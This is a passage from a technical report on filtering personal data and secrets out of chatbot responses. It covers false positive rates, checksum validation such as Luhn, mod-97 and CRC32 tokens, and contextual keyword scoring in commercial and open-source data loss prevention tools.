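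A bigger problem is that the test included almost nothing that a number pattern could wrongly flag. The business terms listed in the paper include "forklift operation" and "Northwind Logistics", and only "OSHA 10", a safety certificate, contains digits. A phone pattern can't match any of these. A résumé with a ten-digit licence number or a product code would have been a better test.

Name detection could fail on this test, and at first it did. The trained model mistook "jack" in "pallet jack", a warehouse tool, for a person's name. Yashwant and colleagues added the word to a list of exceptions before they measured the perfect score, and they advise every project to make such a list. But a team can only list mistakes it has seen, and a small synthetic test contains only the look-alikes its writers thought of.

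### The missing measurements on chatbot conversations

Real conversations would be the obvious test for a chatbot filter, but they rarely come with labels that mark the personal data. *Veil-Then-Reveal* (2026), which tests a way to replace personal data in prompts with realistic substitutes, uses WildChat, a similar collection called ShareGPT, and AI4Privacy, which consists of text from templates. It measures detection on AI4Privacy because only that dataset has labels. Privacy also limits what researchers can publish. Hsu and Berlin calibrated their detector's false positive rates on WildChat, but all their printed examples come from synthetic text.

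Uppala's 32 collections contain no chatbot logs either. OpenAI's detector did very differently on the collections that resemble what a chatbot might handle:

| Collection | Kind of text | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI4Privacy | Text from templates | 0.86 | 0.85 |
| Gretel (English) | Financial documents | 0.64 | 0.49 |
| Kiji (English) | Customer support | 0.46 | 0.84 |
| SPY medical | Medical consultations | 0.32 | 0.82 |
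| SPY legal | Legal questions | 0.31 | 0.81 |

A company that tested only on AI4Privacy would expect about one in seven flags to be wrong, but on the medical and legal questions about two in three were wrong. Uppala tells engineers to expect "false-positive rates of 40–55%" outside finance, meaning the share of flags that are wrong. That range is too low for the medical and legal sets.

Some of those errors may come from the scoring or the labels rather than the detector. Uppala counts a flag as correct only if it starts and ends on exactly the right characters, so finding an address but leaving out the flat number counts as both a wrong flag and a miss. The labels also have gaps. OpenAI's (2026) model card for the detector describes a manual review of its apparent errors on AI4Privacy's data. Many of the flags counted as wrong were correct, because the dataset's makers hadn't labelled the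 personal data. OpenAI could fix some kinds of labelling error with rules, but the rules didn't find unlabelled names.

Khanmohammadi and colleagues' search for secrets in real chats provides the closest thing to a precision figure for patterns. Only 111 of the 1,380 conversations that their regular expressions flagged contained real secrets, a precision of about 8%. The patterns were only the first step of the search, so a company would probably want stricter ones for blocking. Precision on the model's responses alone could be lower, since users supplied most of those secrets.

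*ChatBench* (2025) has a much smaller sample and used a language model instead of text patterns. Its researchers had 823 people answer test questions with a chatbot's help, then used GPT-4o to check each person's conversations for personal data. GPT-4o flagged three people, one of whom appeared to have shared personal details. With only three flags, the true precision could be anywhere from about 1% to 91%.

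### How far web text can stand in for model output

Web text is a good source of look-alikes. Chatbots write code, summarise papers and describe products, so their responses will also contain integer limits, version numbers and product codes. The order of difficulty should also be the same in chatbot responses, since an email address has the same syntax wherever it appears.

The precision figures carry over much less well, because they depend on how common the real targets are. Subramani and colleagues estimate that the Pile has about 0.8 real phone numbers per million tokens. Hsu and Berlin found phone numbers in 0.41% of WildChat conversations, which would be at least two per million tokens if those conversations averaged 2,000 tokens. If a filter caught all of them and raised wrong flags at the same rate as on the Pile, its precision for phone numbers would be about 40%, roughly twice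 as high as on the Pile. The conversation length is a guess, and Hsu and Berlin's numbers may include foreign formats that a US pattern would miss, but web text can make a filter look less precise than it would be on chats.

The rate of wrong flags will also vary by product. A coding assistant writes far more integers and version strings than a travel assistant. A maths tutor's answers are full of numbers, which is why *Utility-Preserving De-Identification for Math Tutoring* (2026) examines numbers that detectors mistake for personal data. A company could get a better estimate by counting wrong flags per million tokens in the parts of a corpus that resemble its product, such as The Stack for a coding assistant. It could then combine that rate with the base rate in its own traffic.

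Models also produce a kind of look-alike that is much less common on the web. Subramani and colleagues gave Pythia-6.9b, an open model trained on the Pile, up to 80 tokens of the text before each of the 483 real items from their hand check. The model completed 13.6% of the items exactly. It reproduced about 20% of the email addresses, but only 2 of the 61 phone numbers without a country code. It got the area code right for 12 of those 61.

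For 10 of the 61 numbers, the model began with the right area code and got the rest wrong. Pythia is an old model that wasn't trained as a chatbot, and newer models may behave differently. But an invented number with a real area code passes every format check, and it may well appear in the text as somebody's phone number. It could belong to nobody or to a stranger, and a reviewer can't easily tell which.

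## How much does checking a number's structure help?

Structural validation checks a string's length, issuer prefix and checksum, which is one or more characters calculated from the others. The checksum test is usually the most powerful part. For example, a card issuer calculates the last digit of a payment card number from the other digits, so a filter can repeat the calculation and reject any string whose last digit is wrong. An invented phone number can pass every format check because most of its digits can take any value.

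### The Luhn check on a card number

Card issuers use the Luhn algorithm, which Hans Peter Luhn of IBM devised in the 1950s to catch errors in typed numbers. It has four steps:

1. Starting with the second digit from the right, double every other digit.
2. If a doubled digit is more than 9, subtract 9 from it.
3. Add up all the digits, including those that weren't doubled.
4. Accept the number if the total is a multiple of 10.

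Take 4012 8888 8888 1881, a test number that payment companies publish so that developers can try out their software:

| Step | | | | | | | | | | | | | | | | |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 4 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 1 | 8 | 8 | 1 |
| Doubled | 8 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 16 | 8 | 16 | 8 | 16 | 8 | 16 | 8 | 2 | 8 | 16 | 1 |
| Minus 9 | 8 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 7 | 8 | 7 | 8 | 7 | 8 | 7 | 8 | 2 | 8 | 7 | 1 |

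The last row adds up to 90, so the number passes. If its final digit were 2, the total would be 91 and it would fail. The check catches any error in a single digit and any swap of two neighbouring digits, except a swap of 0 and 9.

The shop's order number from the first example, 4111 1111 1111 1111, also passes, with a total of 30. But it is another published test number, and most order numbers would fail.

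### The mod-97 check on a bank account number

An international bank account number (IBAN) has up to 34 characters. It starts with a two-letter country code and two check digits, and the rest identifies the bank and the account. A made-up British example is GB82 WEST 1234 5698 7654 32. To check it, a program does the following:

1. Move the first four characters to the end, which gives WEST12345698765432GB82.
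2. Replace each letter with a number, from A = 10 to Z = 35, which gives 3214282912345698765432161182.
3. Divide by 97 and accept the IBAN if the remainder is 1.

Many programs can't handle a 28-digit number directly, but they can divide it by 97 in pieces. The first nine digits, 321428291, leave a remainder of 70. Putting 70 in front of the next seven digits gives 702345698, which leaves 29. Repeating the step gives 297654321, which leaves 24, and then 2461182, which leaves 1, so the IBAN passes. If the last digit of the account number were 3 instead of 2, the final remainder would be 28 and the IBAN would fail. A full validator also checks that the IBAN has the right length for its country, which is 22 characters for Britain.

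### How many random strings pass

For any first 15 digits of a 16-digit string, exactly one of the ten possible final digits makes the Luhn total a multiple of 10, so 1 in 10 random strings passes. Dividing by 97 leaves one of 97 possible remainders, which are about equally common for random strings. Only one remainder is correct, so about 1 in 97 strings passes. A 32-bit checksum can take 2^32 values, so a random one is correct about 1 time in 4.3 billion.

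An experiment with a different purpose roughly confirms the first figure. The privacy tool in *Veil-Then-Reveal* encrypts each card number into another string of digits of the same length, which behaves like a random one. Of the 1,014 card numbers it detected, 8.5% became strings that still counted as valid card numbers.

A real number always passes if the writer copied it correctly. The likelihood ratio of a passed check is therefore 1 divided by the share of look-alikes that pass. The table shows what each check would do to a pattern whose precision was 1% or 10% beforehand, if all the look-alikes were random:

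| Check | Random strings that pass | Likelihood ratio | Precision, from 1% | Precision, from 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Luhn | 1 in 10 | 10 | 9% | 53% |
| Mod-97 | 1 in 97 | 97 | 49% | 92% |
| 32-bit checksum | 1 in 4.3 billion | 4.3 billion | Nearly 100% | Nearly 100% |

In the million-response example, a second check as strong as mod-97 would raise precision from 9% to about 90%.

US bank routing numbers have a checksum as strong as Luhn. A program multiplies the nine digits by 3, 7, 1, 3, 7, 1, 3, 7 and 1 and adds the results, and the total must be a multiple of 10. *SurrogateShield* (2026), a system that replaces personal data in prompts before a language model receives them, uses both checks. About a tenth of serial numbers and tracking codes will pass Luhn, so the paper overstates the check when it describes it as eliminating false positives from them.

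Some important identifiers have no checksum. The IRS, the US tax agency, describes the nine digits of a social security number as an area number, a group number and a serial number, with no check digits. A filter can reject numbers that the government never issues, such as those starting with 000, 666 or 9, or those with a group of 00. But about 89% of random nine-digit strings would pass these rules, so passing them gives a likelihood ratio of only 1.1. The area-code rules for phone numbers are a similar check.

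Card numbers also have issuer prefixes. Visa numbers start with 4, and Mastercard numbers with 51 to 55 or 2221 to 2720. Together these ranges cover 20% of random 16-digit strings, so the prefix test has a likelihood ratio of 5. Adding the Luhn check would raise the ratio to 50 if the look-alikes were random. AWS says that Macie, its service for finding sensitive data in stored files, requires a card number to have 13 to 19 digits, a standard prefix and a correct Luhn digit.

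The prefix test is less dependable than its average suggests, because a company's order numbers often share their first few digits. The test rejects none of them if they start with 4, which is a valid prefix, and all of them if they start with 7.

### A comparison on web text

*Detecting Personal Information in Training Corpora* (Subramani, Luccioni and colleagues, 2023) compared a detector that checks these structures with one that does not, running both over the Pile and C4's 365 million documents. The first, Presidio, applies the Luhn check to card numbers and mod-97 to IBANs. The second was a set of plain regular expressions.

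Presidio raised far fewer flags for both types:

| Corpus and type | Plain patterns | Presidio | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| C4, card numbers | 344,771 | 61,405 | 5.6 times |
| C4, IBANs | 53,806 | 4,777 | 11 times |
| The Pile, card numbers | 19,092,364 | 741,815 | 26 times |
| The Pile, IBANs | 1,637,235 | 7,601 | 215 times |

If both tools matched the same strings, all of them random, the checksums would reduce card flags by a factor of 10 and IBAN flags by a factor of 97. Real numbers pass the checks, which makes the reduction smaller. But both reductions in the Pile are larger than these factors, so the checksums can't be the only difference between the tools.

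The counts don't show how many flags were right, so the researchers checked a random sample from C4 by hand, with 200 flags for each type and tool. They scored each tool on what they call detection accuracy, which measures how well the flagged text overlaps with real personal information of any kind, and on precision, which also requires the right label. A phone number flagged as a card number can get full marks for detection accuracy.

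For card numbers, plain patterns had an overlap score of 11.9% and Presidio 13.1%, which makes Luhn look almost useless. For IBANs, the scores were 15.2% and 98.5%. If the plain patterns' scores were precisions, the pass rates would predict about 57% for card numbers with Luhn and 95% for IBANs with mod-97. The prediction for IBANs is close to Presidio's score, but the one for card numbers is far too high.

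Most of that failure comes from using the wrong score. The table repeats the calculation with precision:

| Type | Score | Plain patterns | Predicted with checksum | Presidio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Card number | Overlap | 11.9% | 57% | 13.1% |
| Card number | Precision | 0.5% | 5% | 2.5% |
| IBAN | Overlap | 15.2% | 95% | 98.5% |
| IBAN | Precision | 7.5% | 89% | 98.5% |

Only 1 of the 200 card flags from the plain patterns was a real card number. Most of the 11.9% came from other personal information, such as phone numbers. Phone numbers should be no more likely than product codes to pass the Luhn check, so the check removes about 90% of both and barely changes the overlap score.

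A rough calculation supports this. If the overlap score is simply the share of flags that are personal information, 100 plain card flags consist of 0.5 real card numbers, 11.4 pieces of other personal information and 88.1 pieces of junk. A Luhn check would keep the real card numbers and about a tenth of the rest, leaving 0.5, 1.1 and 8.8. The overlap score would be about 16%, close to Presidio's 13.1%.

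The precision figures for card numbers are consistent with the prediction but too uncertain to confirm it. One of the plain patterns' 200 flags was a real card number, so their true precision could be from about 0.01% to 3%. For Presidio, 5 of 200 flags were real (2.5%), so its true precision could be from about 1% to 6%.

The remaining difference between card numbers and IBANs has two causes. Mod-97 is almost ten times as strong as Luhn, and the plain IBAN pattern raised fewer wrong flags for each real number, about 12 compared with 199 for cards. Dividing by the likelihood ratios leaves about 0.13 wrong flags for each real IBAN and 20 for each real card number. Luhn removes most of the wrong card flags, but card numbers are so rare on web pages that most of the remaining flags are wrong.

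The sample also allows a rough test of recall. If 7.5% of the plain IBAN flags in C4 were real, the patterns found about 4,000 real IBANs. Presidio's figures imply about 4,700. For card numbers, the estimates are about 1,700 for the patterns and 1,500 for Presidio. So Presidio doesn't seem to have lost many real numbers, although the card estimates depend on only six confirmed numbers. Both tools could also have missed the same numbers, such as partly masked ones.

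The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of checksums, because the tools differ in other ways. Presidio combines patterns with trained models, while Subramani and colleagues wrote their own regular expressions, with separate ones for different card companies. Presidio was more precise on phone numbers (95.5% against 67.5%) and email addresses (99% against 74.5%), neither of which has a checksum. It was less precise on IP addresses, partly because it often flagged a single colon as an IP address. A better experiment would run the same pattern with and without the checksum and hand-check the strings that the checksum rejected.

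Neither tool did well on numbers that have no checksum and are just a run of digits. None of the 400 flags for social security numbers was correct, and only one of Presidio's 200 flags for US bank account numbers was.

### Twenty chances to pass

A weak checksum is more likely to let through a wrong flag when a response contains many look-alike numbers. Suppose a response lists 20 order numbers, each with 16 random digits. The chance that all of them fail the Luhn check is 0.9^20, or 12%, so there is an 88% chance that at least one passes and the response is wrongly flagged. Luhn would remove 90% of the wrong matches but only 12% of the wrong flags on such responses. With a check as strong as mod-97, the chance of a wrong flag would be 19%.

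The security company Sophos also uses failed checks. Wilson explains in *Sophos DLP enhancements improve detection for OEM partners* that the company's scanner lowers a document's score each time a match fails validation. If 18 of 20 card-like numbers have the wrong check digit, the other two probably passed by chance.

Bayes' rule supports the idea. Suppose a document contains n card-like numbers, of which k pass the Luhn check. Compare two explanations. In one, exactly one of the numbers is a real card number and the rest are random. In the other, they are all random. The likelihood ratio between them is:

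(k / n) / 0.1

The ratio is the share of numbers that pass the Luhn check divided by the 10% expected to pass by chance. A single number that passes gives a ratio of 10, the usual value for Luhn. If 2 of 20 pass, the ratio is 1, so the passes are no evidence of a real card number. If only 1 passes, the ratio is 0.5, which is mild evidence against one. In a list of 20 real card numbers, all 20 would pass, which has a 1 in 10^20 chance of happening with random numbers.

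The method can miss a real card number in a long list of other numbers. A list of one real card number and 19 order numbers would typically produce about three passes out of 20, a likelihood ratio of only 1.5. Wilson doesn't report how often this happens, or any other measured error rate. The method should work best on exported tables and spreadsheets. It helps little with a chatbot's reply that contains a single order number, because there are no failed numbers nearby to count.

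### Look-alikes that pass too often

The 1 in 10 figure assumes random digits, but real identifiers often have structure. The DLP company MIND investigated several customers' complaints about false card alerts and found that all of these customers advertised on Facebook. *The Facebook ID problem breaking your DLP alerts* (Schwartz, 2026) reports that about 13% of a large sample of Facebook IDs passed the Luhn check. A pass therefore has a likelihood ratio of about 7.7 against these IDs, and a campaign report containing 1,000 of them would produce about 130 false matches.

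MIND's data scientists sorted the Facebook IDs and found that the gaps between them were always multiples of 3,333,333. Facebook seems to divide its records among 3,333,333 database sections, each of which creates a new ID by adding 3,333,333 to its last one. All IDs from the same section therefore leave the same remainder when divided by that number. The sample ID 5842543952487337 leaves a remainder of 75,124, as do the other IDs from its campaign. Real card numbers leave scattered remainders, so a statistical test can distinguish a list of Facebook IDs from a list of card numbers.

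Schwartz claims that the test removed these false positives without any risk of suppressing real card alerts. That seems too strong, because if the product judges a whole file at once, it could miss a real card number in a file full of Facebook IDs. The post includes no figures for missed card numbers.

Other identifiers, such as SIM card serial numbers and Canadian social insurance numbers, also pass the Luhn check because they include a Luhn digit. So does the IMEI, a mobile phone's serial number, which has 15 digits like an American Express card number. Correctly copied IMEIs always pass, so the Luhn check has a likelihood ratio of 1 and can't distinguish them from American Express numbers. A filter can use a prefix rule instead, since American Express numbers start with 34 or 37.

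A scanner can also create numbers that look like card numbers when it extracts text from a file. Broadcom's *The Credit Card Data Identifier is generating false positive incidents* describes a spreadsheet in which neighbouring cells each contained four digits, a full stop and four more digits. The scanner dropped the comma between the cells and read two ordinary values as one 16-digit number. Some of these numbers passed the Luhn check and set off alarms. Broadcom addressed this by adding an exception for that exact arrangement of digits, full stops and a comma.

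### Tokens designed for detection

Luhn can't be strengthened now, because billions of cards depend on it. But a company that issues access tokens, which are strings that let programs log in to a service, can choose a better checksum. Older tokens from the code-hosting site GitHub were strings of 40 hexadecimal characters. The hashes that programmers use to identify versions of files have the same format, so a pattern for those tokens would match huge numbers of harmless strings.

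In 2021, GitHub introduced tokens with three parts:

- a prefix for the type of token, such as `ghp_` for a personal access token
- 30 random letters and digits
- 6 characters that encode a 32-bit checksum called CRC32.

The underscore in the prefix doesn't occur in Base64, a common way of writing binary data as text, so an encoded file can't contain the prefix by accident. When GitHub announced the design, it predicted that the prefix alone would bring the false positive rate of its secret scanning down to 0.5%. It didn't say which of the two common meanings of "false positive rate" it was using.

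A scanner can test a GitHub token's checksum offline by recalculating it and comparing the result with the token's last six characters. A random look-alike has about a 1 in 57 billion chance of passing, because six characters drawn from 62 letters and digits have 62^6 possible values and only one is right for a given token. A scanner that checked a million random look-alikes a day would wrongly accept one about every 155 years.

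With odds like these, the remaining false flags are no longer accidental. ASF Tooling's *Draft ASF token standard FAQ*, which discusses a similar format for the Apache Software Foundation, points out that CRC32 doesn't stop deliberate fakes, because it uses no secret and anyone can produce a token with a correct checksum. A keyed checksum would prevent this, but every scanner would then need the key. The draft suggests that a prefix and a 16-bit checksum would probably be enough to guard against accidental matches. A random string passes a 16-bit checksum about 1 time in 65,536.

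To use a checksum, an outside company also has to know how it is calculated. According to ASF Tooling, GitHub introduced another kind of token in 2022 without documenting its format. The new tokens may have no CRC32, or GitHub may include a secret in the calculation. Either way, an outside company can't use a checksum to reject look-alikes of these tokens.

Scanning companies are still tightening these checks. GitGuardian's *Detection Engine Updates Version 2.169* (August 2026) reports that the detectors for three kinds of GitHub token, and for tokens for the software registry npm, now reject anything that fails format validation. It reports a "significant reduction in false positives" on internal benchmarks but gives no figures. It also doesn't define format validation, though the published checksum is an obvious candidate.

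The same release shows that secrets without a fixed structure are much harder to detect accurately. To reduce false positives for passwords and other random-looking strings, GitGuardian added exceptions for particular look-alikes, such as cryptocurrency wallet addresses that mining programs send in the password field. Each exception removes one known source of errors, whereas a checksum also works on look-alikes nobody has seen before.

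For some keys, GitGuardian also checks with the service whether the key works. This check can be wrong because some company networks route requests through an intermediary that may reply in place of the real service, which could make a useless key look valid. Since the August release, GitGuardian treats two kinds of Microsoft Azure key as valid only if the reply has the content that the real service would send.

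### Valid numbers that aren't secrets

A filter can't check every card number it finds with a bank, so it often has to rely on the Luhn checksum. *How can I validate if a number is a legitimate credit card* (2012), from PCI SSC, the card industry's security standards body, warns that the Luhn formula shows only that a number is possible, not that a bank has issued it or that the card is active.

Published test card numbers are the easiest false positives to prevent. They pass the Luhn check because developers need numbers that payment software will accept, and a coding assistant that helps with an online shop will probably write them often. According to AWS, Macie ignores a list of test numbers that the card companies have reserved, and an output filter could use a similar list.

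Card numbers that the model has invented are harder to screen out by structure. If the model chose the digits at random, 10% would pass the Luhn check. The real share could be higher, because training data contains many valid card numbers and models can also apply the Luhn algorithm when a user asks for a realistic example. An invented number of this kind would pass every structural test but would probably belong to nobody.

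Inventing a valid GitHub token is much harder. The token needs a correct CRC32 checksum, which a model can easily calculate with a programming tool but is very unlikely to guess. If a response contains a token with a correct checksum, the model most likely copied it from its input, a connected file or its training data. A correct checksum doesn't prove that the token works, since the owner may have cancelled it.

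### Real numbers that fail

Strict validation also rejects real card numbers that somebody has mistyped or partly hidden. The Luhn check catches every single-digit error, so a filter that requires a pass will miss every card number with exactly one wrong digit. Such a leak can still do harm, because for each of the 16 positions, exactly one replacement digit makes the total a multiple of 10. Someone who guessed that one digit was wrong would have 16 candidates to try, including the real card number. If a single digit is hidden instead, it can be calculated from the others.

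Lowering the detection threshold won't necessarily recover card numbers that fail validation. *Why a Credit Card Number Was Not Detected*, a support page from the data loss prevention company Nightfall, explains that the company's product applies three validation tests before it calculates a score. A number that fails any of them gets no score, so the customer's threshold makes no difference.

According to the same page, the most common cause of a reported miss is that the customer tested the product with an invalid number or one of the wrong length. The same problem could affect research on synthetic text. If a dataset's makers filled in card numbers with random digits, 90% would fail the Luhn check, and a detector that used the check would appear to have very low recall.

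Some detectors deliberately leave validation out. Hsu and Berlin label a number as a card number if the text presents it as one, even when its checksum is wrong. They argue that validity rules differ between countries and change over time, so a later step can apply them more reliably than a trained model can. They add that an application may also want to review partly masked numbers, which a strict check would throw away.

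*Veil-Then-Reveal* uses detectors that validate numbers, but adds patterns that check only a number's shape, including one that accepts any run of 13 to 19 digits as a card number. With these patterns, recall for social security, phone and card numbers rose from 43–79%, depending on the language model, to 96–98%.

That gain doesn't measure how much the Luhn check hurts performance, because the figures combine three types of number, only one of which has a checksum, and the text came from templates. The researchers also don't report precision, which could be poor, since the card pattern would match a timestamp in milliseconds or a 13-digit book number. Wrong flags probably matter less in their system than in an output filter that blocks responses, because their system puts the original values back into the model's answer. A wrong flag there does little harm unless the model needs the actual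 digits, for example in a calculation.

Nobody seems to have measured what share of real card numbers in chatbot responses would fail the Luhn check. If it were 5%, requiring a pass would remove 5% of the correct flags and about 90% of the random look-alikes. That is worthwhile for a filter that blocks responses automatically, but less so for a search through old logs after a known leak, when missing a card number is worse than having to read some extra flags.

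A filter can also treat a failed check as evidence instead of automatically ruling the number out. With the same 5%, a failure has a likelihood ratio of 0.05 / 0.9, or 1/18, which reduces a 50% chance that a number is a card number to about 5%. If a response introduces the number with "the card we have on file is", and that wording alone makes a card number 99% likely, the failed check lowers the probability only to about 85%.

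## How much does the surrounding text help?

The words around a number can be stronger evidence than its checksum. A number that follows "your tracking number is" probably isn't a card number, even if it passes the Luhn check. Contextual scoring uses such words to raise or lower a filter's confidence in a match. Most products do this by searching a stretch of text around the match, called the proximity window, for keywords from a list.

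### Microsoft's rule for card numbers

Purview, Microsoft's data loss prevention product, has more than 300 built-in detectors. According to Office 365 for IT Pros' *How to Test a File Against DLP Sensitive Information Types* (2026), companies also use it to stop Microsoft's Copilot assistant from reusing sensitive files in its answers. Microsoft's *Credit card number* gives the rule for cards, which works as follows:

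1. Find 14 to 19 digits in a card company's format, leaving out numbers reserved for testing.
2. Drop the match if it fails the Luhn check.
3. Search within 300 characters for a card keyword such as "mastercard", a security keyword such as "cvv2", or an expiry date.
4. If any of these is there, give the match high confidence, with a value of 85. Otherwise, give it low confidence, with a value of 65.

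Context can't help the filter detect a mistyped card number, because step 2 has already dropped it. A keyword counts only if all of it falls inside the window. In an example from Microsoft's *Learn about sensitive information types*, a name that starts inside a 250-character window but ends outside it doesn't count.

This version of the card rule dates from July 2024. In February 2026, Microsoft announced in *Removing support for relaxed proximity matching in out-of-box sensitive information types* that all of Purview's built-in detectors now apply their windows strictly. It warned that some customers would see fewer detections but gave no figures. The card rule may also have changed. When Office 365 for IT Pros uploaded a book chapter to Purview's new test page in March 2026, the card results apparently included four medium-confidence matches, a level that the 2024 rule doesn't have.

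The 2024 keyword list is broad. It includes "discover", "mc", "transaction number" and "reference number", so a receipt with a 16-digit transaction number could produce a high-confidence match if the digits pass the Luhn check. In *Microsoft Default Credit Card Number is not working effectively*, a post on Microsoft's user forum, harish93 (2025) complained of this kind of error, with transaction numbers, tracking IDs, receipt numbers and Microsoft's own support tickets flagged as cards. One reply recommended acting only on high-confidence matches. That should help with tracking IDs, but "transaction number" is itself one of the keywords that produce high confidence. The reply's other suggestions, such as a 64-character window and a list of words that cancel a match, look more promising.

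Microsoft recommends high-confidence patterns when a policy requires a small number of matches, say five to ten, and low-confidence patterns when it requires 20 or more. Low-confidence patterns are risky for lists even at that threshold, because a spreadsheet with 200 random order numbers that start with a valid card prefix would contain about 20 that pass the Luhn check.

### How Presidio and Google score a match

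Presidio gives each pattern a starting score between 0 and 1 and raises it if a context word is nearby. The tutorial Microsoft's *Example 6* uses US zip codes. Any five-digit number fits the pattern, so the starting score is only 0.01. If the word "zip" is nearby, Presidio adds 0.35, and it raises the result to 0.4 if it is still lower than that:

new score = max(0.01 + 0.35, 0.4) = 0.4

Both constants are defaults that a developer can change. Adding 0.45 instead of 0.35 would produce a score of 0.46 for the same text.

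The filter flags a match only if its score reaches the threshold. Microsoft's *Presidio Analyzer API Reference* gives a default threshold of 0, so Presidio returns every match. NeMo Guardrails, NVIDIA's toolkit for adding filters to chatbots, can run Presidio on a model's output, and NVIDIA's *Presidio Integration* gives a default threshold of 0.2. At 0.2, the filter ignores a bare five-digit number but flags one with "zip" nearby. NVIDIA's example of a stricter setting is 0.6, which would ignore the tutorial's zip codes even with "zip" beside them.

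Google's data scanner rates how likely a match is on five levels, from "very unlikely" to "very likely". Google Cloud's *Match likelihood* defines the levels by the number and strength of the signals, such as a passed checksum, a distinctive format or a contextual clue. Customers can add their own clues, which Google calls hotwords. For example, in Google Cloud's *Customizing match likelihood*, a string in the medical record number (MRN) format 123-4-56789 is rated "possible" on its own. If "MRN" or "medical" appears in the ten characters before it, a hotword rule changes the rating to "very likely".

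By default, Google's service returns every match rated at least "possible", so it returns the numbers in this example with or without the hotword. To benefit from the rule, a company has to raise the minimum level or start the pattern at a lower one. A hotword can also lower the level. If the shop made "order number" a hotword with an adjustment of −1, a "possible" match beside it would become "unlikely", and the service would not return it by default.

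The size of the context window also varies between tools. Google lets customers choose a window of up to 1,000 characters, according to its technical reference. Presidio's default is the five words before a match and none after it, according to documentation from Tessl, a third party. With that setting, the words "zip code" raise the score for 90210 in "My zip code is 90210" but not in "90210 is my zip code".

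### What "85% confident" means

People chose these scores by hand, although they look like probabilities. An older Microsoft help page, *What the sensitive information types in SharePoint Server 2016 look for*, describes the policy as "85% confident" in a match with a card keyword nearby. The 85 is a constant in the rule's definition, so it is the same for a bank's customer letters and a parcel company's tracking emails. Microsoft now treats every value from 76 to 100 as high confidence, so custom rules with values of 77 and 99 are in the same class.

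The products disagree even about a simple case, a card-like number that passes the Luhn check:

| Product | No card words nearby | Card keyword nearby |
|---|---|---|
| Purview | Low (65) | High (85) |
| Presidio | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Google | Possible or likely | Likely or very likely |

Google's entries are ranges because its definitions overlap. Presidio's score is already at the maximum without context. Stantchev (2026) explains in *Hardening x402* that Presidio's patterns score 0.85 or 1.0, depending on whether a checksum confirms the match. He calls these scores heuristic weights rather than probabilities. If Presidio used the same scores in Subramani and colleagues' comparison on web text, card matches that scored 1.0 had a precision of 2.5%.

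Fixed scores can also make the threshold useless, because a threshold can't separate matches that all have the same score, whatever the text. Stantchev tested Presidio on 2,000 synthetic payment requests from AI agents, all in English, and moved the threshold from 0.3 to 0.7. The F1 score only fell from 0.899 to 0.898, because every pattern match scored at least 0.85. The F1 score itself may be different on real traffic.

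Some filter scores measure severity rather than confidence. AWS's *Score definitions* distinguishes the confidence score of its sensitive-information filter from the severity scores of its content filters. A severity score measures how strongly a text matches a category such as violence, and AWS warns that it doesn't measure the model's confidence.

### Turning a keyword into a likelihood ratio

A company can replace a hand-set weight with a measured one if it has labelled examples. Suppose the shop collects 1,000 card-like numbers from its assistant's responses, all of which pass the Luhn check. Reviewers find that 100 are real card numbers, and an engineer counts how many of each kind have a card keyword within 300 characters. These figures are invented:

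| | Real card numbers | Look-alikes |
|---|---|---|
| Keyword nearby | 90 | 180 |
| No keyword nearby | 10 | 720 |
| Total | 100 | 900 |

The likelihood ratios are:

keyword nearby: (90 / 100) / (180 / 900) = 4.5

no keyword nearby: (10 / 100) / (720 / 900) = 0.125

In this example, 100 of the 1,000 matches (10%) are real. Of the 270 with a keyword nearby, 90 (33%) are real, compared with 10 of the 730 without one (1.4%). A missing keyword is stronger evidence than a present one here, because it divides the odds that a match is real by 8, while a present one multiplies them by 4.5.

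A keyword's precision depends on the base rate. If half of the Luhn-valid matches were real, 82% of those with a keyword would be real. If 1 in 100 were real, the figure would be about 4%. Purview would assign the matches with a keyword a confidence value of 85 in both cases. For 85% of these high-confidence matches to be real, about 56% of all Luhn-valid matches would have to be real.

The ratio is less certain when the sample is smaller. With these counts, a 95% interval for the ratio of 4.5 runs from about 3.9 to 5.2. With a tenth as many examples in the same proportions, it would run from about 2.8 to 7.1. Both intervals assume that the examples are independent.

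### Two clues at once

Suppose the engineer also looks for expiry dates and finds one near 60 of the 100 real card numbers and 90 of the 900 look-alikes. An expiry date then has a likelihood ratio of 0.6 / 0.1 = 6. Multiplying this by the keyword's 4.5 suggests that a match with both clues has a ratio of 27, which would raise precision from 10% to 75%.

That is correct only if the two clues are independent among the real card numbers and also among the look-alikes. They probably aren't. A look-alike with an expiry date nearby is often a reference number on a receipt, and a receipt that shows an expiry date nearly always has the word "card" or "Visa" on it as well. Say that both clues appear near 58 of the real card numbers and 81 of the look-alikes:

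likelihood ratio of both clues = (58 / 100) / (81 / 900) = 6.4

precision with both clues = 58 / (58 + 81) = 42%

The expiry date alone had a ratio of 6, so the keyword adds almost nothing. Multiplying the two ratios double-counts the fact that the text is a receipt.

The simplest remedy is to measure each combination of clues directly, as above. But ten clues have 1,024 combinations, too many to measure with most labelled samples. A statistical model such as logistic regression can fit all the clues' weights together instead, so that evidence shared by overlapping clues isn't counted twice.

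It is usually safer to multiply the effects of a keyword and a Luhn check, because the digits of an order number don't depend on whether the word "card" is nearby. The exception is text about payment software, where published test numbers pass the check and appear near words like "card".

### Numbers in maths lessons

The subject of a conversation can also be a clue. *Utility-Preserving De-Identification for Math Tutoring*, published in February 2026, examined 115,620 messages from 1,000 sessions on an American tutoring platform. The platform had already used Presidio, with some rules of its own, to remove personal data. Of the 4,648 messages it had altered, 65% contained redactions that the researchers judged to be mistakes. More than 99% of the driver's licence redactions were mistakes. In one case, the software had apparently removed the decimal digits from the answer to 9351 / 7.

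The researchers then divided each session into mathematical and other segments. A message with a high density of maths terms and expressions started a mathematical segment, and neighbouring messages joined it if their meaning was similar enough. In the mathematical segments, 520 of the platform's redactions were right and 2,539 were wrong. Elsewhere, 1,455 were right and 929 were wrong. These counts give a likelihood ratio from real data:

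redaction in a mathematical segment: (520 / 1,975) / (2,539 / 3,468) = 0.36

redaction elsewhere: (1,455 / 1,975) / (929 / 3,468) = 2.75

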